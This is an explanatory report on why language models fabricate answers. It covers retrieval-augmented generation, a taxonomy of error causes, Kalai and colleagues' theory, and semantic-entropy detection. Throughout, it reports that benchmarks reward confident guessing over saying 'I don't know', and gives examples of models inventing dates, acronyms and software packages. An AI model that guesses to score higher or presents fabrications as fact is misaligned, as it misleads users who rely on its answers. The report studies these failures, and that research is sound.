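# Retrieval as a Remedy for Fabricated Answers in Language Models

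## What kinds of false answer does a language model give, and which remedy is proposed for each?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers. Retrieval is a widely used technique for reducing these errors. A search system finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in 2020. How much retrieval helps depends on why the model would have been wrong without it. A model can make up an answer because it lacks a fact, repeat a falsehood from its training text, fail to produce a fact it has stored, or misread a document in its input.

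Researchers tend to call all of these false answers "hallucinations", but they do not agree on what the word covers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classified 91 papers with the word in their titles, all from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40% of them hallucination meant any factual error, in 35% only a confident or plausible one, in 21% text unfaithful to a supplied document, and in the remaining 4% text that contradicts itself. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination by comparing a model's output with what the model had access to, and they measure factual accuracy separately. Under their definition, a false answer that agrees with false training data is not a hallucination. Judging whether retrieval works requires a narrower term, so this report uses "fabrication" to mean a confident, specific answer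 that the model made up, with no basis in its training data or in the documents supplied.

### Where a model's facts come from

In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, billions of numbers also known as weights, until it assigns a high probability to the words that come next. The model learns facts through these adjustments. If thousands of passages mention, in various wordings, that Paris is the capital of France, the adjustments tend to make "Paris" likely after "the capital of France is". A fact that appears only once may not change the weights enough for the model to state it later. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from its weights alone, without documents. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn this text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions.

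Pretraining favours plausible text, whether or not it is true. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls this the most basic reason for false output, because the most likely continuation of a question is a fluent, confident-looking reply even when the model does not have the answer.

A model's training data also ends at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff, which for OpenAI's GPT-5 is September 2024. Coverage differs by subject, so a model may be current in one field and a year behind in another. Much material from before the cutoff is missing too, such as a company's internal files. Retraining a large model is expensive, and developers rarely do it just to update the facts.

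Retrieval adds information without touching the weights. A typical system works like this:

1. The operator gathers a collection of documents, splits them into passages and builds an index. In many systems a separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a question arrives, the system converts it into an embedding too and picks out the passages whose lists lie closest. Many systems run an ordinary keyword search alongside, because a search by meaning can miss an exact name or number.
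3. The system puts the best few passages into the model's input together with the question, sometimes after a further round of ranking.
4. The model generates its answer from the whole input, and may cite the passages.

Each of these steps can fail on its own. The collection may lack the document, the search may return the wrong page, or splitting the text may separate a date from the sentence that explains it. Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if the same question is asked later without the document, the model is no better able to answer it than before.

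### One question, four ways to get it wrong

Suppose that a user asks when the Velmore Bridge opened. The bridge is invented; let the true answer be 1931.

First, a model has a knowledge gap if its training data never mentioned the opening. It still answers "1924", in the same tone it would use to name the capital of France, and may well answer "1938" on a second attempt. Both answers are fabrications. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a real case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

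If the training data instead included a popular travel guide that dated the opening to 1913, and dozens of websites that had copied the guide, the model would answer "1913" and would probably go on doing so however often the user asked. This is a learned falsehood, because the model is accurately reproducing data that is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses familiar human misconceptions to make the point that a wrong answer need not be a random guess. Consistent errors can therefore escape a detector that looks for disagreement among repeated answers.

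Recall failure is odder, because this time the training data included an accurate town history and the model stored the date, yet it still gets the answer wrong. When given the relevant page of that history up to the words just before the year, the model continues with "1931", but when asked only the question, it answers "1924". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may correctly answer that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

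A fourth model has a page in its input with two dates for the Velmore Bridge, its opening in 1931 and its widening in 1958. The model answers that the bridge opened in 1958 and cites the page. This is a grounding failure, meaning that the document supplied or cited for a claim does not support it. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better-scoring models and attributed 83% to mishandling of the supplied text and 17% to facts brought in from outside it.

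A true answer can also be a grounding failure. If the page covered only the widening, and the model answered "1931" from its weights, the date would be right but the page would not support it. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term "grounding violation" for a system that answers without support from its document collection, and distinguishes this from factual error. Accuracy tests cannot detect the violation when the model's memory happens to be correct, but the system may later give a false answer to a question where its memory is wrong or empty.

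The model with the gap and the model with the recall failure both answered "1924". The two errors look the same to the user, though only the second model had the correct date in its weights.

### A gap does not have to produce a fabrication

Fabrication is one possible response to a knowledge gap. A model with no date for the Velmore Bridge could instead abstain, that is, decline to answer or reply "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues imagine two similar models, one that signals its uncertainty and one that always guesses when unsure. Both can have stored the same information, but only the guesser fabricates. The guesser also scores higher on most tests, because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns none.

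Data from Bang and colleagues help separate a gap in a model's knowledge from the model's response to that gap. They asked thirteen models from 2024 about things that do not exist, including an animal named *Penapis lusitanica* and a printer from the fictitious brand JetPrintIMIO. No model could have stored facts about these things, so every model had the same gap. Yet Llama-3.1-405B went along with the false premise about 7% of the time, GPT-4o about 42% and Mistral-7B about 86%. If missing information were enough to cause fabrication, these rates should have been similar.

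Evidence from inside the models supports this. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produced its first word, they compared the score of its most likely opening for an answer with the score of its most likely opening for something like "I don't know". The difference between the scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the scores still favoured answering. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of control, not knowledge. Their unanswerable questions either had no definitive answer or came with a text that lacked the answer, so the result may not hold for facts that a particular model happened not to store. But it does show that a model can contain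 a signal that information is missing and still answer.

Developers can train a model to say when it does not know an answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* proposes asking a model the same question in several wordings and, where it is not reliably right, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) to say that it does not know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced incorrect responses without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Neither procedure adds new facts about the world to the model.

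However, a model that abstains more often can also give fewer correct answers. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably trained on, Bang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the time and GPT-4o only 4%. When they did answer, the Llama model was wrong 27% of the time and GPT-4o 45%, but GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly, against 32% for the Llama model. Someone who needs the opening date of a bridge gets little help from a model that declines to answer. Retrieval is attractive mainly because it could let the model give the correct date instead of abstaining.

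### Sorting errors by what was in the training data

Ravichander and colleagues classify false answers by looking at the pretraining data instead of the model. HALOGEN is a benchmark, a standard test set, of 10,923 prompts across nine kinds of task, from biographies to computer code, and its classification has three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training data, and the model got it wrong anyway.
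- Type B: an incorrect fact was in the training data, or a fact that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither a correct nor an incorrect version was there, and the model over-generalised.

Type C corresponds to a model filling a gap in its knowledge by making something up, which Ravichander and colleagues call "fabrication." Type B includes learned falsehoods, but also information that is correct in the training data and wrong in another context. For example, a module name may be correct inside a programmer's private project but wrong when a model recommends it as a public software package. Removing falsehoods from the training data might not catch such a case, because the name was correct where it appeared.

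Type A is the hardest to translate. It is not equivalent to recall failure, because a model may not have stored a fact that was in its training data. If the town history gave 1931 and training left no trace of it, the model has a knowledge gap, but its answer of "1924" is still a Type A error. Calderon and colleagues would count that as a failure of encoding, their word for storage in the parameters, and not of recall. Searching the training data cannot distinguish the two failures, so someone has to test the model.

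An error can be both Type A and Type B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of a training collection that contains accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" has made both kinds of error. For tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising an article, they add a fourth source of error without a letter, inferences that the text does not support (grounding failure).

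### The argument that matches remedies to causes

False answers with different causes should have different remedies. The argument examined below proposes retrieval for fabrication and decontamination, which means removing or correcting false material in the training data, for learned falsehoods. The argument has six steps, and each is tested separately.

1. Fabrication does not come from false statements in the training data. The test is whether models fabricate even when their training data is accurate, and whether researchers who trace false answers back to the data find a false original there.
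2. So cleaning the training data will not stop fabrication. This depends on what cleaning turns out to cure when someone tries it.
3. Fabrication comes from missing information. To check this, one must be able to tell a missing fact from a fact the model cannot recall. Asking the same question many times helps as well, because scattered answers suggest a guess.
4. So supplying the correct information when the model answers will stop fabrication. Here the evidence is how much retrieval reduces fabrication, and why models still fabricate after retrieving documents.
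5. A learned falsehood comes from false statements in the training data. Tracing answers to the data tests this directly. Repeated questioning tests it indirectly, since a learned falsehood should come back much the same each time.
6. So the data must be cleaned. Experiments with cleaned data bear on this step, and so does the contest between a retrieved document and what the model learned. If the document reliably wins, cleaning is optional.

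Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that ordinary pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They expect errors in the text to make the problem worse, so their result doesn't imply that clean data is pointless.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is more doubtful. A model fabricates an answer when it lacks information and guesses, and "missing information" describes only the first of these. Retrieval removes the need to guess when it delivers the right page and the model uses it, but when the search comes back empty, the model still lacks the information and still tends to guess. Ravichander and colleagues think retrieval could work for rarely mentioned facts but not where the collection lacks the relevant information, in which case they would rather have the model express its uncertainty. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) grants that retrieval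 reduces hallucination substantially, but argues against the stronger view that retrieval or better memory access can solve it altogether. It points out that a model with perfect retrieval can still misinterpret what it receives or fail to reconcile conflicting facts, and that looking things up does not help when the answer has to be inferred.

Step 6 has a different weakness. Even if a learned falsehood comes only from false data, it does not follow that the data is the only place to intervene. Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that have reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions without changing the pretraining data. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) recommends retrieval for skewed and conflicting training data, and fine-tuning on fact-checked text for data of poor quality, so pairing one remedy with one cause is not standard practice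 in the field. Cleaning the data can also replace a learned falsehood with a knowledge gap. If every page that dates the Velmore Bridge to 1913 is deleted and nothing is added in their place, the model may answer "1924" instead.

Two of the four causes do not appear in the argument. For recall failure, Calderon and colleagues recommend post-training that improves how a model uses what it has stored, or letting the model generate intermediate reasoning before it answers. For facts that a model never stored, they recommend a larger model or broader training data. They do not consider retrieval because they study models without external tools. Retrieval could in principle fix a recall failure too, since the model could read "1931" instead of remembering it. In a grounding failure, the model misreads correct information that is already in the input, so sending more of it does not address the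 error. Ravichander and colleagues say only that the errors they found in summaries call for more robust handling of meaning, which mostly restates the problem.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for invented answers. The word comes from clinical work with patients, typically with brain damage, who give false accounts of their own past or present without meaning to deceive. Two prominent definitions of the term for language models conflict.

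Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed, a number that determines the chance element in the model's choice of words. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it was trained on erroneous data, and consider it unhelpful to group the two mechanisms together. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary.

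Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as a confident error that no equivalent rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings corrects. If any of these variants produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after experiments in which people readily answer that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no variant produces the right answer but at least one produces a statement of uncertainty, they classify the case as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination.

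An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how the two definitions of confabulation conflict. Asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If the first attempt gives G12D, the answer is a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 definition, because chance decided it. Under Kim and colleagues' 2026 definition it is a semantic illusion, because another attempt produced the correct answer. The Velmore Bridge is the reverse case. A model that learned 1913 from the travel guide and repeats it under every wording confabulates according to Kim and colleagues but not according to Farquhar and colleagues. Both definitions can count an error like Kalai's birthday as a confabulation, provided that no rewording draws out the right date or an admission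 of uncertainty. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

What it means to say that retrieval cures confabulation depends on how confabulation is defined. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the confabulations they study to a lack of knowledge, and suggest retrieval as one response to the questions their method flags. Kim and colleagues propose external knowledge or retraining. They need a broader remedy because their definition includes falsehoods the model has learned, which a retrieved document would have to override. Neither definition identifies a knowledge gap with certainty. In the sotorasib case, the model sometimes gave the right answer, which may mean that it had stored the answer or that it was guessing between two similar names.

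## Why do models fabricate even when their training data is accurate?

The mathematical result by Kalai and colleagues supports the first step of the argument, that fabrication does not come from false statements in the training data. Their proof applies only to base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. Their separate explanation of why guessing survives post-training depends on how developers test their models.

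### Writing a true statement is harder than recognising one

Plausible statements of a given kind, such as statements about when people were born, can be divided into a set V of valid statements, which includes replies such as "I don't know", and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. A base model generates each statement with some probability, and its error rate is the total probability of the statements in E. By assumption, the training text contains nothing from E.

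Now suppose someone writes a test. Half of its items are valid statements sampled from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test: if it assigns an item a probability above 1/|E|, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "invalid". The misclassification rate is the share of wrong labels. Kalai and colleagues prove that

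error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements above the 1/|E| cutoff and the share of the training text that consists of those same statements. If the model gives these statements a total probability of 30% and they make up 28% of the text, δ is 0.02.

The inequality follows from the two ways a label can be wrong. The model labels an error as valid only when it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

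When the model labels a valid statement as invalid, that statement lies below the cutoff. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the cutoff about the same total probability as those statements have in the training text. The valid ones can't account for much of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

For example, with 365 possible dates, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, so |E| is 364. |V| is 2 (the correct date and "I don't know"), which makes |V|/|E| about 0.005. No pattern connects a name to a date, so if the training text never gives certain people's birthdays, the model cannot tell their true birthdays from false ones and labels about half of the test wrongly. Doubling one half gives 1, so the error rate is at least 1 − 0.005 − δ. If δ is small, the model gets nearly all of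 these birthdays wrong, much as someone picking dates at random would. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so the misclassification rate is low and the inequality allows for a model that rarely misspells.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody has a list of the birthdays missing from a model's training data, but the Good-Turing method can estimate how often a question will concern one of them. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the method estimates a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet in the net. This is because, if the naturalist takes out one of the 100 at random, there is a 20% chance that its species will be missing from the other 99.

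Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to facts that follow no rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all posts about such facts appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated base model should fabricate about half of the ones it generates. Kalai and colleagues extended the analysis to include questions and the option to abstain. In their version, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

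In the proof, an ideal learner remembers everything it has seen, even once, so its errors fall on people whose birthdays it has never seen. The number of birthdays seen exactly once only indicates how many such people there are. A real model also forgets some of what it saw once, so it can make more errors than the minimum given by the proof.

The 20% estimate leaves out three corrections that lower it: δ, the small ratio 2/364, and a sampling term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With 100 million examples, the sampling term is about 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum error rate is roughly 18% minus δ. With one million, the term is about 0.12 and the minimum is roughly 8% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20% in this example, so for large training sets the estimate is close to the best a calibrated model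 can do.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not solve the problem, as that learner shows. It memorises every date it has seen. For people whose dates it has not seen, it says "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks a date at random. People who write about the Velmore Bridge usually know when it opened, so their texts give a date. A model that imitates these texts will give a date too, whether or not it has one stored. A revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), rejects the idea that removing errors and including abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. This supports the second step of the argument, that cleaning the data will not stop fabrication, at least for base models and facts without a pattern.

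Facts that appear only once in the training data do not account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Authors publicise their work, so the title of a real article tends to appear many times, in places such as personal pages, CVs, indexes and other articles. Few titles should appear only once, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the weights have to hold much else besides article titles. The model can then lack facts that its training data contains. In that case, they argue, it makes sense for the model to consult a database of facts when it answers, even if the database adds nothing to the training data.

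### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 true film records that list two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the share that appeared exactly once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but these models became less calibrated as records seen only once became more common.

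The researchers then fine-tuned four older language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Again, the models generated fewer falsehoods when fewer biographies appeared only once. These experiments are the most direct evidence for the first step of the argument, because the models fabricated even though the data they learned the facts from contained no falsehoods.

Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce fabrication by deliberately miscalibrating models. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training, the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition raised the rate, but early repetition cut it by 8 to 10%. Developers normally remove duplicates from training data. This could increase fabrication, because facts that were repeated then appear only once.

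But the 40% applies to biographies that the model generated freely, not to answers to questions. The repetition makes a model more likely to write about people it has learned well, but a user who asks about a particular person has already chosen the subject. When the researchers prompted the T5 model for particular facts, it did slightly worse than the same model without the repetition. The models were also small and the biographies artificial. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tested, reviewed it for the journal.

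### What calibration has to do with it

The guarantee is only useful if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make it small. If a base model gives too much total probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model to improve prediction, so it should remove such a simple imbalance. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. However, Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration over everything a model might write.

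"Calibration" has other meanings as well. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of miscalibration, including samples that do not match a given distribution and confidence that does not match correctness. The theorem concerns something close to the first. A base model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being Adam Kalai's birthday is perfectly calibrated in that sense. But when it generates an answer, it has to pick one date, and the sentence it writes does not show that the other 364 were equally likely.

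A badly calibrated model can avoid the errors that the theorem predicts. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. Nor does one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise abstains. Both are poor at predicting text, which is what pretraining optimises. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

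Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. The best-known proof, by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli in 2024, shows that for any language model there is some possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), a different Xu objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so their number is finite. The proof also allows only one correct answer per question, which makes "I don't know" an error. Xu (2025) reports that Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but show that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

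Xu nevertheless thinks that some hallucination is inevitable, because a useful system has to generalise to situations that its past experience does not cover. He does not think abstaining is much of a solution, because a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a good objection to abstaining whenever the exact answer is not in memory, but a weaker one to abstaining on birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

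*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a large range of questions. A model without access to the facts it is missing can therefore avoid fabrication in principle, but only by answering fewer questions.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training teaches models to accept that trade-off to some extent. But when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different wrong answers, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". All three chatbots had been through post-training, so the theorem about base models cannot explain these errors on its own.

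Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the fabrication to how models are graded. Under the usual rule, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing has the better expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and can both answer the same 60 questions correctly. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses on those 40 and gets four right.

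| | Model A (abstains) | Model B (guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong | 0 | 36 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 64 |
| Score with one point off per error | 60 | 28 |

Model B wins under the usual rule although more than a third of its answers are false. Two OpenAI models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

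Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply that does not help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests does little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. They would prefer the main benchmarks to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question.

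The *Nature* version adds an experiment in which four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. But with one point deducted for each error, Gemini 3 Pro's average score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.52, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made all four models more reliable.

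This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing. It is weaker evidence that the tests are why models guess, because that depends on how much benchmark scores influence what developers train and release. Kalai and colleagues say, without measuring the effect, that developers effectively optimise for these scores throughout development. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, so a lower accuracy score does not always prevent the release of a more cautious model.

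### Why the analysis also covers models that search

Kalai and colleagues also apply their analysis to models that retrieve documents, since the inequality holds however a model arrives at its probabilities. But the minimum error rate it implies may be low for such a model. If the search returns a page with the right birthday, the model can easily tell the true date from the 364 false ones, which lowers the misclassification rate and therefore the minimum error rate.

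Grading is a bigger problem for retrieval. Suppose Models A and B both get a search engine that finds 30 of the 40 missing answers, so each can now answer 90 questions correctly. The search returns nothing useful for the last 10, and Model B still gains a point on average by guessing. Retrieval has cut its wrong answers from 36 to 9, a large improvement, but has not made it abstain when the search fails. In a blog post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues add that no amount of search will bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

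### Obscure facts and invented ones

If a model guesses whenever it lacks a fact, it should guess as readily about things that do not exist as about real things it knows little about. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that mainly tests long conversations, includes a smaller experiment relevant to this, with 350 short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists showing in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. Questions about real and invented items used the same templates.

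Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles have no consistent trace in the training data, whereas obscure real ones often have some. They call this a "dangerous middle zone", where the model has seen enough for a guess to have some chance of being right. Following Kalai and colleagues, they think this chance gives the model an incentive to guess.

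If they are right, retrieval could help most where models guess most, because a search engine can find a page about "Surface 6". No page exists about the invented painting, so abstaining is the only good response.

The explanation is a hypothesis that the experiment did not test. Fan and colleagues did not check what the models' training data contained or whether a model had stored the facts it got wrong, so some errors on real items may be recall failures. Invented titles might also sound slightly off, which a model could detect without tracking which facts it has stored. Tests by Bang and colleagues also showed that models do not reliably abstain when asked about invented things.

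How often models guessed also varied with whether they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often.

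## What does asking the same question many times reveal?

A model that fabricates a date for the Velmore Bridge should give different dates when asked repeatedly, while a falsehood it learned in training should recur. If this pattern were reliable, anyone could tell the two apart by repeating the question, without access to the weights or the training data. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which vary between answers.

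### How semantic entropy works

Repeated answers can differ because a model usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how large a part chance plays. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it follows the calculated probabilities. Semantic entropy measures the resulting variation in three steps:

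1. The model answers the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers at temperature 1.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups by meaning. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and puts the two together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "It opened in 1931" and "The opening year was 1931" pass this check. "It opened in May 1931" entails "It opened in 1931", but not the reverse, so these two go into separate groups.
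3. Each group gets a probability p, and the semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, that is, minus the sum of p times its natural logarithm over all the groups.

In the simplest version, p is the group's share of the answers. Suppose five of ten answers give 1924 for the bridge, three give 1938 and two give 1907. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different answers give the maximum, 2.30 nats. A more elaborate version calculates p from the model's probabilities for the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well. Counting also works on chatbots whose probabilities are unavailable.

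### How well the test worked on older models

The main experiments used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models released in 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 questions from each of five collections, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and simple arithmetic problems. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, so the models had to rely on knowledge stored in their parameters.

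They scored the test by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

These scores measure how well the test predicts wrong answers, whatever their cause. Consistent errors lower the scores, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the test detects arbitrary errors. They also infer that arbitrary errors made up a large share of these models' mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the models lacked the relevant facts.

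The test fails on common misconceptions, as we would expect if models repeat learned falsehoods each time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of a widespread myth. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and correct ones 0.060, so the models were nearly as consistent when they were wrong as when they were right.

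In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt instead of relying on random variation between answers. They gave 16 older models multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options or of the worked examples. They called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time. Accuracy was similar on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, but most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while most on Med-HALT were unstable.

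Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how consistently they answer. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but reordering the options changed Llama2's answer at least once on about 60% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama3. Ganesh and colleagues found that the scores from four common hallucination detection methods separated stable from unstable answers much better than correct from incorrect ones.

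### Variation that has nothing to do with missing facts

Answers can also vary when the model knows the fact. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", so the test put them in different groups and raised a false alarm. A question with several good answers, such as a request to name a bridge from the 1930s, would cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish between uncertainty caused by limited information and uncertainty inherent in the data.

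Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, try to make the measurement more robust. They point out that sorting answers one at a time into strict groups makes the result depend on the order of the answers, and a single mistaken judgement about meaning can split a group. Their method gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and lets an answer belong partly to several groups. "1998" and "1 October 1998" could then count as close instead of different.

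Li and Du also replace the usual entropy with Rényi entropy, ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α), where α controls how much weight the largest groups get. If nine answers agree and one differs, the usual entropy is 0.33 nats, but Rényi entropy with α = 2 is only 0.20, so a single stray answer matters less. This example uses simple shares, whereas they apply the formula to numbers derived from the overlapping groups. They report more stable and more accurate estimates, particularly with few samples. However, ten identical wrong answers give an entropy of zero under either formula.

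### Fabrications that come back every time

The prediction that fabrications vary assumes that a model without a fact gives many answers about the same probability. That may be true of birthdays, but a model can also have a default guess. Suppose most bridges with similar names in its training data opened in 1924, so it gives "1924" a 95% probability for the Velmore Bridge. If asked ten times, it would answer "1924" every time in about 60% of trials, since 0.95 to the power of 10 is about 0.6. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that a preference for one answer on each question could account for nearly all the agreement among wrong answers in the open-weight models it examined.

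The best evidence for stable fabrications comes from computer code. Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, and models often recommend packages that do not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten repeats and 39% never did. Deleted packages, which might have left real traces in the training data, accounted for only 0.17% of the invented names.

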